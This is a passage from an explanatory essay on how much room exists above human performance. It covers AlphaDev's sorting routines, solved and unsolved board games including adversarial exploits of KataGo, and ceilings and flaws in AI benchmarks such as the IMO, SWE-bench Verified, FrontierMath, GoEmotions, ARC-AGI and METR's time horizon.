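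With AlphaDev's smaller set of instructions, people had already written the shortest possible program for sorting four items. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, proved that the sorting itself needs at least 20 instructions. Loading the numbers takes four more and storing them another four, for a total of 28. The human benchmark was already that short, so AlphaDev could only match it. Ullrich and Hack still found a faster program than the earlier ones, because programs of the same length can take different amounts of time to run. Their search ran on an ordinary notebook computer and was about a hundred times faster than AlphaDev's. People with good conventional search software therefore had little or nothing to gain from AlphaDev for these small routines.

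### How much faster?

DeepMind's team added versions of the new routines to LLVM's standard sorting library, the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. Mankowitz and colleagues report that sorting became up to 70% faster for lists of five items and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000.

The 70% figure compares the new code with what the library used before, and part of the gain came from removing branches, which a traditional sorting network would also have done. Mankowitz and colleagues also tested AlphaDev against human routines built from sorting networks, for lists of up to three, four or five items. AlphaDev's fastest programs took only 4–6% less time than these stronger routines. Its shortest program for up to five items had 63 instructions, 45% fewer than the human routine's 115, so how much a program could be shortened was a poor guide to how much faster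 it could run.

When sorting exactly three items, AlphaDev may not have beaten the best human code. Neri wrote a plain version in an ordinary programming language that ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's on the machines he tried. Two compilers turned it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's program has. Neri doesn't claim to have invented it, since it is so simple that someone had very likely written it before.

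AlphaDev did much better on a routine that decodes numbers in one of Google's data formats. Its program was about three times as fast as the human benchmark, even though the task is no broader than sorting five numbers. The most likely explanation is that people had spent decades improving small sorting routines and had given less attention to the decoding routine.

In the blog post *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) say they believe many improvements exist at the level of individual processor instructions that would be hard to find in a high-level programming language, because storage and operations are more flexible at the lower level. A high-level language hides details of the machine, which puts some programs out of reach. The lower-level language therefore allows more methods, although it is more concrete, and so it counts as the broader description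 in the set-inclusion argument.

A wider choice of methods can allow better results, but it also makes them harder to find because the search takes longer. The search for three items took more than three days, and Mankowitz and colleagues say the same approach is infeasible for four or more. Mankowitz and Michi accept that working with individual instructions becomes limiting as programs get longer, and say they are also exploring high-level languages.

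### Sorting long lists, or not sorting at all

AlphaDev's routines made little difference to large sorts because they handle only the last small pieces of a long list. The broader task of sorting the whole list faster left much more room, and human engineers had already used some of it. In *Modify std::sort*, LLVM contributor nilayvaish (2022) changed how the library splits a list into smaller parts. This cut the time to sort 262,144 random whole numbers by 52%, from 62.6 to 30.1 nanoseconds per item. So the broader task had a higher ceiling, but the human result improved too, by far more than AlphaDev's later gain of 1.7%.

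The description can get broader still. Someone who asks a travel website for the cheapest of five flights doesn't need the flights in order. Each comparison rules out one flight, so finding the cheapest takes four comparisons instead of the seven needed to sort all five. If the site has saved the answer from an earlier request, it needs no comparisons.

But any competent programmer knows these shortcuts. If "sort the flights and show the first" becomes "show the cheapest flight", the best possible result and the programmer's both improve from seven comparisons to four, so headroom stays at zero. A large website offers many more ways to avoid unnecessary work, and its engineers have probably missed some, so headroom on "answer the user's query faster" is unlikely to be zero. We can't tell from the description how large it is, because that depends on what the engineers have missed.

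### Multiplying ten-digit numbers

More freedom can also remove nearly all the headroom. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 single-digit multiplications and a lot of carrying. Few people could do this in their heads without a mistake, so if the measure is the share of exactly correct answers, most people would score close to 0% out of a possible 100%.

If the task becomes "get the product by any means", the same people can type the numbers into a calculator with enough digits. They will fail only when they mistype, so their score rises to nearly 100%. The ceiling stays at 100%, because a computer could already multiply perfectly unaided. Headroom therefore falls from almost the whole scale to a percentage point or two.

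There is still a lot of room to be faster than a person, because typing twenty digits takes a person at least several seconds. The extra speed would matter to someone with a million multiplications to do, but if any means are allowed, that person can use a spreadsheet.

Grace suggests that the gap between AI agents and people with tools is "conceivably" small for large, important tasks. She reasons that using one's own ability tends to be smoother than using a tool, so people who are quick at mental arithmetic, for example, may use it more often and buy cheaper groceries. But she doubts that it helps them much with a large financial decision, where getting out a calculator takes very little of the total time.

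If Grace is right, the advantage of built-in ability shrinks as tasks get larger, which goes against the idea that broad tasks leave more room. But she also lists advantages other than convenience. An agent can consider the final goal at every step, whereas a tool that does one part of the work has no information about that goal. This advantage might well grow with the size of the task, though she is unsure how much it matters. There may also be no tool that offers the same ability as the agent.

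The two examples differ in the methods the broader description adds. People already have calculators, so allowing one helps them but not the machine. Working with individual processor instructions adds an enormous number of untried programs, which a computer can test far faster than a person can. Broadening a task is most likely to increase headroom when it adds good methods that people are bad at finding or carrying out.

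### Four ways to be broad

"Run a profitable company" is broader than "win this endgame" in four ways. It leaves the choice of method open, requires more skills, takes longer to produce a result and has a less clear measure of success. These differences have different effects on headroom.

| What changes | Ceiling | Human reference | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| More freedom of method | Rises or stays the same | Usually rises, especially with tools | Can go either way |
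| More component skills | Depends on the limit of each part | Falls for one person, less for a team | Often grows |
| Longer wait for the result | Usually falls | Usually falls | Can go either way |
| Vaguer measure | Undefined until someone chooses a measure | Also undefined | Hard to measure |

Few people are excellent at everything, so a task that needs many skills gives one person more chances to fall short. Suppose an online shop gains customers in ten stages, from seeing an advertisement to paying, and only some of the people at each stage go on to the next. If the owner keeps 90% as many people at each stage as the best possible owner would, the shop ends up with 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the customers it could have had. The owner's headroom is 10% at each stage but about 65% overall.

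A team can recover much of this loss. If each of the ten stages has a specialist who reaches 98%, the shop gets 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, though real teams lose some of that advantage through poor coordination. Whether the human reference is one person or a team therefore matters more for a task with many parts than for a single-part task.

The result also depends on how the parts combine. If the owner instead runs ten separate shops and each earns 90% of its maximum profit, the total is still 90% of the maximum, so headroom is no larger than for one shop. If one step is a bottleneck, improving the others may hardly help.

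**Delayed results.** A decision whose effects take years to appear usually has a lower ceiling, because later events are harder to predict from the information available at the start. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue on similar grounds that AI systems would have a smaller advantage over people in long-term strategy. The ceiling falls less if the decision-maker can change course along the way, as a company manager usually can.

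Long waits for results also make it harder for people to learn. Someone who makes a decision every working day and sees the result that evening gets about 10,000 results in a 40-year career, while someone who makes five-year plans gets eight. The planner is likely to fall further short of the best performance possible with the same information, even though that best is also lower. Headroom grows only if the lack of practice lowers people's performance more than the extra uncertainty lowers the best possible performance.

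Waiting a long time to measure results can also hide headroom. Suppose a better manager would earn a company £10,000 more through one decision at the start, while luck typically moves profits by £10,000 a day in either direction. After one day, the gain is as large as the typical effect of luck. If the days are independent, good and bad ones partly cancel out, so the typical effect of luck grows with the square root of time, reaching £100,000 after 100 days. The £10,000 gain remains, but it is then too small to detect from one company's accounts.

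Repeated decisions have the opposite effect. If the better manager earns an extra £1,000 every day, the advantage after one day is a tenth of the typical effect of luck. After 100 days both are £100,000, and after 10,000 days the advantage is ten times the typical effect of luck. So a task that takes a long time may be one where superior skill is nearly impossible to detect or one where it eventually becomes obvious.

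Even "make sorting faster" is vague, because it doesn't specify which lists to sort. The change to LLVM's library that halved the time to sort random numbers made sorting 45% slower for lists of the same length that were already in order, at 1.35 nanoseconds per item instead of 0.93. If a program sorts as many random lists as ordered ones, its total sorting time falls by about half, but averaging the two percentage changes gives an improvement of only about 3%. If 99 lists in 100 are already in order, the new code is slower overall.

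The same measurements therefore show that the old code had a lot of headroom, hardly any, or none that this change could use, depending on how people fill in the missing details. The vagueness allowed these different answers but didn't create any headroom.

"Run a good company" leaves much more unspecified. One person might judge the company by next year's profit and another by whether it survives for thirty years, and a manager close to the ceiling on one measure may be far from it on the other. Without an agreed measure, nobody can show that the manager has done as well as possible. People can easily mistake this for evidence that someone could do much better.

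## How much room did board games leave above human champions?

Headroom is easier to estimate in board games than almost anywhere else. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, whereas a company has no agreed measure of success, and programs can play each other millions of times. If a game has no luck or hidden information and must end eventually, every position also has a definite value, which is the result when neither side makes a mistake. Such a game therefore has a ceiling on performance, even if nobody has worked it out.

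### Checkers

A game is *ultra-weakly solved* if someone has proved what the result of perfect play is without finding a strategy that achieves it, as with Hex on large boards. It is *weakly solved* if people also know such a strategy from the starting position, and *strongly solved* if they have computed the result for every position that can arise.

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, weakly solved checkers and found that perfect play leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to examine one by one. Their computers worked backward from the end of the game to find whether each of the 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces was a win, loss or draw. Another search went forward from the opening until it reached those positions. It could skip most positions along the way, because a single good reply by White is enough to prove that a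 Black move doesn't win. The forward search still took roughly 10¹⁴ steps, and the whole project ran from 1989 to 2007, with one long break.

The best human player was already close to this ceiling. Marion Tinsley dominated checkers for four decades, and Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues (1996) describe him in *CHINOOK* as about as close to perfection as a person can be. He won one game and drew 13 in a 1990 exhibition against their program, Chinook, then won four, lost two and drew 33 in a 1992 match against it. Schaeffer counts those two defeats as only Tinsley's sixth and seventh since 1950, though the 2007 paper reports only three losses between 1950 and 1991.

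If a perfect player had taken Tinsley's place in 1992 and drawn the two games he lost, the score would have risen from 20.5 points out of 39 to 21.5, or from 53% to 55%. This assumes that the openings were fair, and a perfect player might also have won more games. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human.

Human knowledge of checkers was good but not perfect. Grandmasters had suspected for decades that the game was a draw, and when the Alberta team compared the main lines of its proof with published human analysis, it found only unimportant errors. But Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* shows a position that masters had considered a win for White for 97 years, until Chinook refuted that judgment in less than a second.

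A strategy that never loses may not be the one that wins most often. The checkers proof guarantees at least a draw, but it may not show how to exploit an opponent's losing mistake. So the best possible score against human players can be much higher than the best possible score against a perfect opponent.

### Poker

In poker even a perfect player loses some hands, so the ceiling is an average result over many hands. The usual target is an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat in the long run if the players take turns as dealer. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) reported that they had "essentially weakly solved" a two-player version of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. It was the first competitively played game with hidden information to be solved in this sense.

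The word "essentially" allows for a small error. The best possible opponent would win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the program, Cepheus (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Someone who played this perfect counter-strategy for 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands and expect to win about 60,000 big blinds. But the result of one hand typically varies by about 5 big blinds, so luck would typically move the total by 5 × √61,000,000, or about 39,000. Cepheus would therefore still have about a 6% chance of being ahead after the 70 years.

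Human players fell well short of this standard. After the announcement, visitors to a website played more than three million hands against Cepheus. The Alberta researchers took the 821 players with at least 500 hands, ranked them by their results in some of their games and then measured their losses in the others, so that lucky players wouldn't look skilful. The top fifth lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the bottom fifth lost 225. A professional commonly hopes to win about 50 thousandths per hand from a weaker opponent.

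These visitors may not have been professionals, and professionals were probably closer to the ceiling. Polaris, an earlier program, narrowly lost to professionals in 2007 and narrowly beat them in 2008. Cepheus won less per hand from Polaris, and from every other older program the team tested, than from the best visitors.

Some of those older programs lost to Cepheus at a low rate but would have lost heavily to an opponent who knew their weaknesses. A program's results against good opponents can therefore be a very poor guide to how it would do against the opponent best able to exploit it.

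### Chess ratings

Nobody has solved chess, which has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, so estimates of headroom rely on ratings. The Elo system predicts a player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating)/400))

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
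| 800 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |

Magnus Carlsen leads the international chess federation's December 2026 list with a rating of 2804, ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura on 2792, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who test chess programs, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games on a May 2026 list. If the two ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen would score about 0.3% against Stockfish, or one draw in roughly 150 games.

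Chess ratings for people and for programs aren't on the same scale. The rating formula uses only differences, so adding 300 points to every program's rating would leave all predictions for games between programs unchanged. Only games between people and programs could show how the two scales line up, and very few have been played recently. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess with a rearranged back row. The 264-point difference doesn't mean that the program is that much better at one variant. Programs are certainly far above the best humans, but a gap of a thousand points is only a rough guess.

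Estimates of perfect play are even less reliable. Around 2011, the computer scientists Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth compared the size of players' errors with their ratings and extrapolated to a player who made none. This gave a rating of roughly 3600, about 800 points above Carlsen. However, they used a chess program of the time to judge the errors, so a player with "no errors" was one who always played the moves that program rated best. Later programs are much stronger and would sometimes have correctly rated a different move higher.

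### Why the best programs draw so often

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may use any chess program. Most games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws, and a player can take the title with only two wins in 16 games. The simplest explanation is that chess is a draw with perfect play and a person with a strong program and plenty of time rarely makes a losing mistake.

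If so, there is very little room above these players, as measured by results from the normal starting position, because even a perfect player would rarely beat them. If a perfect player won 10% of games against them and drew the rest, it would score 55%, an advantage of only 35 rating points. If it won 1% and drew the rest, the advantage would be 3 or 4 points.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the players often use the same programs. If all of these programs misjudged some type of position, both players might miss a win there, and the game would look like a fair draw. Programs that work in quite different ways also tend to draw with each other, which makes a very large shared misjudgment less likely but doesn't rule it out.

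In faster games, even the best programs still make losing mistakes. *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026) reports 27,000 short games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other programs. Stockfish drew 62% of them, won 33% and lost 5%. The openings may explain some of the losses, because testers usually start games from prepared positions that can favour one side. Organisers of major computer tournaments deliberately choose unbalanced openings, since otherwise nearly every game would be a draw.

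### Giving grandmasters a head start

The human baseline in correspondence chess is a person using a chess program. Grandmasters playing without one are much further from perfect play. The clearest evidence for this comes from odds games, in which the stronger side starts with fewer pieces.

In 2007 the program Rybka played eight games against grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, starting each one a pawn down, and won 5.5–2.5. In 2016 Komodo played four games against Nakamura, then one of the world's best players, giving him a different head start each time. It drew the first three and won the fourth. In 2020 Komodo started each game a knight down against grandmaster David Smerdon and lost the match 5–1. Since then, versions of the program Leela Chess Zero trained to play with a handicap have regularly beaten grandmasters in fast games after giving up a knight.

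A perfect player with an extra knight would almost certainly win every game. A grandmaster who loses with that advantage must have made mistakes that outweighed the knight, so these games put a lower bound on how much room there is above human play at that speed. The bound would be smaller in slow games, where people make fewer mistakes.

Programs that win at knight odds need more than knowledge of perfect play. If a position is lost, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so perfect play gives no reason to choose one over another. Against a person, a program does better by keeping the position complicated and avoiding trades. A program that has learned this can get better results against grandmasters even if it is no better against other programs.

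### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually of 19 by 19 lines, and try to surround more territory than the opponent. A weaker player can start with several stones already on the board, so the gap in skill between two players can be measured in these handicap stones. Strong professionals used to estimate how far they were from perfect play in the same way.

Those estimates changed after 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, 4–1. Arbital quotes an unattributed remark that players had believed they were one or two stones below God, but after playing AlphaGo thought the gap was more like three or four. If this view was common, professionals had underestimated the room above them by about half.

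Handicap games since then support at least part of the revision. In January 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, a two-stone handicap and won. In 2019 Lee Sedol played three games against the South Korean program HanDol. He received a two-stone handicap in two of them, winning one and losing the other, and lost the game without a handicap.

These results put the best programs roughly two stones above leading professionals, so perfect play must be at least that far above the professionals too. Nobody knows how much further it is, because researchers have solved Go only on very small boards. The estimate of "three or four stones" was also a guess, made by people who had just learned that their previous guess was wrong.

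### How amateurs beat superhuman programs

Go programs looked unbeatable by people until late 2022, when a team from MIT, Berkeley, the safety organisation FAR AI and elsewhere trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest available. The program repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and was trained to exploit its weaknesses rather than to play well in general. This training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

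The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a setting well above human strength, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. It let KataGo form a large ring around a small group of stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring, and losing the ring decided the game.

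People could learn the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without computer help during play. The trick also worked on other leading Go programs.

KataGo's developer added positions of this type to its training, which largely stopped the original attack. In 2024 a team again led by FAR AI tested that defence and two others, one that alternated rounds of attack and retraining and one that used a different kind of neural network. New attacks trained against each defended program won about 78% to 91% of games. Most of these attacks were variations on surrounding a ring.

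A program can therefore be far better than any human on average and still lose to an amateur who knows its weaknesses. Something similar happened in the video game StarCraft II. *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance*, a forum discussion, describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a top player, Serral, but lost to a person who used tactics aimed at the program. One participant points out that where a program's losses occur matters a great deal in a contest. If a program loses 5% of ordinary games, all from one type of position, an opponent who can reach that position every time will win every game.

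The same participant suggests reporting, for any program, the highest-ranked person it beats more than 40% of the time and the lowest-ranked person who beats it more than 60% of the time. For KataGo in early 2023, the first would have been the world champion and the second an amateur.

The attacks also weaken the argument that frequent draws show near-perfect play. Millions of games against itself had not exposed KataGo's problem with rings, because neither side played the moves that exploit it. But nobody has found a comparable weakness in the best chess programs.

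### Beyond games

Outside games, there is often no opponent to test a program against. Manheim gives the example of a program that finds a cancer that no doctor can see on the scan. If doctors' answers are used as the correct ones, the finding counts as an error, and only someone who checks on the patient a year later will find out that the program was right.

Competition makes it possible to measure ability above the human level, but it doesn't necessarily show how far that ability is from the best possible performance. Business and politics also involve opponents, but they have no fixed rules, and nobody can replay the same situation a million times.

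Games give mixed support to experts who say they are near the limit of their field. Checkers masters were mostly right about this, but Go professionals overestimated how close they were to perfect play. The number of possible positions in a game also doesn't reliably show how much room is left above human players. The version of poker that the Alberta team solved has fewer possible states than checkers, but good amateurs still lost money steadily to a near-perfect program.

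Popular games are also a biased sample of tasks, because people tend to stop competing at a game once the best players can no longer improve. Adults don't hold championships in tic-tac-toe, for example. In tournament checkers, players considered the normal starting position boring, so the organisers began choosing the first three moves at random. The games people still take seriously are therefore likely to leave more room above the best humans than a typical task does, so the large lead of programs in chess and Go is a poor guide to how much room there is in accounting or plumbing.

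## Can benchmarks show performance beyond the human level?

Testers can rank chess programs that are far stronger than any human, because the programs can play each other. Most other tests of AI systems are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark usually gives a *bounded score*, such as the percentage of correct answers, which can't exceed 100%. If the best humans score 100%, an AI system can only match them, however much better it is at the underlying skill.

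A benchmark is *saturated* when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. People can mistake saturation for a limit on how well the task can be done. They can also mistake a plateau well below 100% for such a limit when it is caused by errors in the benchmark.

### Perfect scores at the mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for people under 20. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants write full proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours. At the 2026 contest in Shanghai, seven of the 666 contestants got all 42 points. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu then announced that their AI systems had done the same, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026).

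Xiaohongshu says that the organisers marked its solutions, but the organisers do not appear to have publicly confirmed either perfect score. Official graders did mark some AI entries that year. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that their system, built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, received 30 points from these graders, one more than a gold medal required. This makes the companies' account of the marking more plausible, but it isn't evidence of their scores. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that the two companies also left out details such as how many attempts their systems made.

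Other perfect scores have weaker support. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four more systems and reported 42 points for each, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) says that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the marking. AI graders can give too many points. Those used by Moshkov and colleagues gave their entry about 32 points instead of 30, because they scored two proofs too high that the official graders had given one point each. A second, independent panel of AI graders made the same mistake.

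Even if all the perfect scores are genuine, the systems only tied with seven young people, and the scores don't show whether the systems are better. Likewise, the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) lists two American students in joint first place, and their scores don't show which of them is the better mathematician.

An experiment in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) had the same problem. It compared models running in their providers' own agent software with the same models running in an agent system called AutoFyn. On the 2026 olympiad problems, GLM 5.2 went from 20.7 points to 32.0 with AutoFyn, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0. Claude Fable 5 got full marks both times, so nobody can tell from the scores whether AutoFyn helped it. (These marks aren't official. AI models audited the proofs, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits.)

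Six problems are also too few to show how reliable a system is. If it solves each problem independently with probability *p*, its chance of full marks is *p*⁶. A system that solves 90% of such problems has a 53% chance of full marks, and one that solves 99% has a 94% chance. Even a system that solves only 61% would get full marks about one time in twenty. More problems of the same difficulty would distinguish these systems. But if a person and an AI system both solve practically every problem at that level, only harder problems can show which is better.

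Setting harder problems makes it difficult to compare scores over time. A gold medal took 35 points in 2025 but only 29 in 2026. After grading at the contest, sragavan99 (2025) wrote in *IMO 2025* that the exam varies so much that it is essentially impossible to compare one year's AI models fairly with the next's. The best AI scores rose from 35 points in 2025 to a claimed 42 in 2026, but the seven-point difference doesn't reliably measure how much the models improved.

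When scores are tied at the top, testers can compare time or cost instead. Moshkov and colleagues' system finished all four of its fully correct proofs within 76 minutes of the start of a session. But speed on solvable problems doesn't measure the ability to solve harder ones. When the team let the search continue after the deadline, the system took nearly eight and a half hours to find a better answer to Problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave four points out of seven. It never found a better answer to Problem 3.

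### Errors in the benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. A model changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If each of those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and successive AI systems that levelled off there would seem to have reached the limit of the task. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to check the problems most likely to have faults.

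OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This can raise scores, because a model that has memorized the expected solution may pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. A score of 90% could therefore reflect either better programming ability or more memorization. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

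Epoch AI had found errors in its own benchmark too, and in June 2026 it published a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. When Epoch released Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

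The errors can't explain most of that rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were unanswerable, a perfect mathematician would still have scored 58%, so a score of 5% was mostly due to the models' weakness. The 97.6% score also doesn't show how far Astra is ahead of people, because the teams of students and subject experts who together solved 35% in 2025 worked on a different set of problems, before the corrections.

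### Disagreement between human labellers

Some benchmarks have no single correct answer. GoEmotions is a collection of online comments that people have labelled with emotions. Suppose 70% of people would label a comment as anger and 30% as disgust. If the test compares a system's answer with the label of one randomly chosen person, the system does best by always answering "anger", and it will be right 70% of the time. The lowest possible error on any comment is

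lowest error = 1 − share of people who choose the most common label

and the average over all comments is the irreducible error for the benchmark.

Two randomly chosen people would agree about this comment 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A system that gives the majority's answer would agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, so it can beat a typical labeller by 12 percentage points without any deeper understanding of emotion. Agreement between labellers can therefore be well below the highest score a system could reach, although it is often treated as the ceiling.

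Inoshita (2026) explains in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* that the real ceiling is hard to estimate because GoEmotions has an average of only 3.4 labellers per comment. Three people would all give the example comment the same label 37% of the time, which would make the lowest possible error look like zero. The rest of the time they would split two to one, which would make it look like 33%. On average, this method gives 21% when the true figure is 30%, so it makes the room for improvement look larger than it is. Careless labelling has the opposite effect, because mistakes look like real differences of opinion.

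Inoshita tried several corrections for these problems on a widely used classifier, which had an error of 38.8% with seven categories of emotion. Depending on the method, the estimated irreducible part ranged from 38% to 103% of that error. The lowest estimate would mean the classifier could still avoid most of its mistakes, while the highest would mean it already outperforms the best possible predictor. Inoshita treats the highest estimate as a warning about the estimation method rather than as superhuman performance.

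The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks is that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible. The lowest possible error is therefore at least 13%, so no system could match a randomly chosen labeller more than about 87% of the time. This limit applies only to these labellers, instructions and categories, and to systems that see the same text. The labels also record what readers think the writer felt, so a system that was better than readers at identifying what the writer really felt would lose points whenever the readers were wrong.

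### Limits of a family of models

Researchers also estimate error floors from the way models improve as they get larger, but those floors have a different meaning. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 models that answer questions about images, all from the QwenVL and InternVL families. They fitted the results to the formula

error = e + A/N^α + B/R^β

*N* is the size of the model's language component, and *R* is the number of pieces of visual information it receives from the image. The other letters are constants chosen to fit the data. As *N* and *R* grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, and the error approaches *e*.

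*e* was high for some kinds of question, reaching 78% for reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite images. Zhao and colleagues also followed each question through every size of model in a series, and in 31% of cases the models averaged less than 20% correct. They call this persistent error a "cognitive ceiling".

Even if this is a ceiling for these models, it may not be one for the task. The formula predicts how the same kind of model would perform if it were larger and received more visual detail. A model with a different design or different training might answer the same questions easily, and so might a person, though the analysis doesn't include people. If the images lacked the necessary information, models would have to guess, and they would get about 25% of four-option questions right. Scores below 20% may instead come from a bias that the models share or from mistakes in the answer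 key.

The value of *e* is also an extrapolation, sometimes from very little data. For InternVL, the number of visual pieces typically increased by only 22% across the whole range of image sizes, so the results provide little information about the effect of a large increase.

### The people behind the human score

A claim of superhuman performance also depends on the quality of the human score. The underpaid annotators whom Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues described in 2023 were an extreme case, but many newer human scores also come from very few people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has collected human scores for 17 benchmarks, including these:

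| Benchmark | People tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | People with, or working towards, a PhD in the field | 81.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI | 69.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | People with, or working towards, a PhD in another field | 21.9% |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | One three-time IMO gold medallist | 90% |
| MATH | One computer science PhD student | 40% |
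| OSWorld (using a computer) | Computer science students new to the software | 72.4% |
| SimpleBench (everyday reasoning) | Nine non-specialists | 83.7% |
| VPCT (predicting how objects move) | Three volunteers | 100% |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gets 25%. If the ceiling is 100%, the room above experts is 25% of the range between guessing and the ceiling using the first score, and 40% using the second. Part of the difference may come from the selection of the Diamond questions, which favoured ones that GPQA's own experts had answered correctly and non-experts had got wrong. This raises those experts' score and lowers the non-experts', which is why the non-experts appear to do worse than chance despite being educated and having an incentive to do well.

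Some figures in the collection aren't test results. The expert score of 89.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, is an estimate by the benchmark's authors. The expert score on PRBench, a finance benchmark, is the rate at which experts agreed with each other.

The Lab used these scores to place people and AI models on a single scale of ability. When it included all 38 benchmarks, average humans ranked above experts. The average people had mostly taken tests of common sense, which are easy for people but hard for AI, while the experts had taken difficult science tests. Removing eight benchmarks put the groups in the expected order, but most groups still had only two to four scores. The "Top Performer" level is based on only two scores, one from the IMO medallist and one from a leading player at guessing where photographs were taken. The Lab's forecast that AI will reach that level by October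 2027 is therefore very weak evidence about when AI will match the best people in most fields.

Human scores on a benchmark can depend as much on the time limit as on expertise. Epoch AI's FrontierMath teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems. If a team's five or so members divided up the work, each problem got about one hour of one person's time, but many FrontierMath problems take experts much longer. The teams' scores are therefore a fair measure of what such people can do in an afternoon, but they are a poor guide to how well the same people would do if they had a month.

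Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in a paper for the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference. According to the Lab, they concluded that existing baselines were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support comparisons between people and AI. They proposed a checklist for future studies. The Lab's own list of what varies between studies suggests that a reader would need to know how many people took part, what incentive they had to try hard, how long they had and which tools they could use.

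### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consist of puzzles that need little specialist knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People who took the test scored 60% on average. This leaves 40 percentage points of headroom above the average person, and a system that scored 90% would be superhuman by that standard. But at least two people solved each task, so there is no headroom for a system to outperform the group as a whole.

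ARC-AGI-3 also scores efficiency, but its score can hardly show how much more efficient an agent is than the human reference player, only that it is more efficient. The score for a level is the squared ratio of the reference player's actions to the agent's, capped at 1.15. An agent reaches this cap with about 7% fewer actions than the reference player. One that needs half as many would score 4 without the cap, but also gets 1.15. The reference player is also only slightly better than the typical finisher among ten members of the public, so beating that player falls well short of beating the best human.

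This limit now matters in practice. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that includes OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Astra may have earned the second score by matching the reference player on almost every level, or by doing better on some levels and worse on others.

Publishing the number of actions would show when a system has a large lead over people. The ceiling would still be hard to find. For many games, a computer could work out the shortest solution, but even a perfect player who is new to the game would usually need more actions than that, because some have to be used to discover the rules.

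### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, so its scale has no maximum score. A model's *time horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It has risen from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. But METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

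METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. In a simple form, the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

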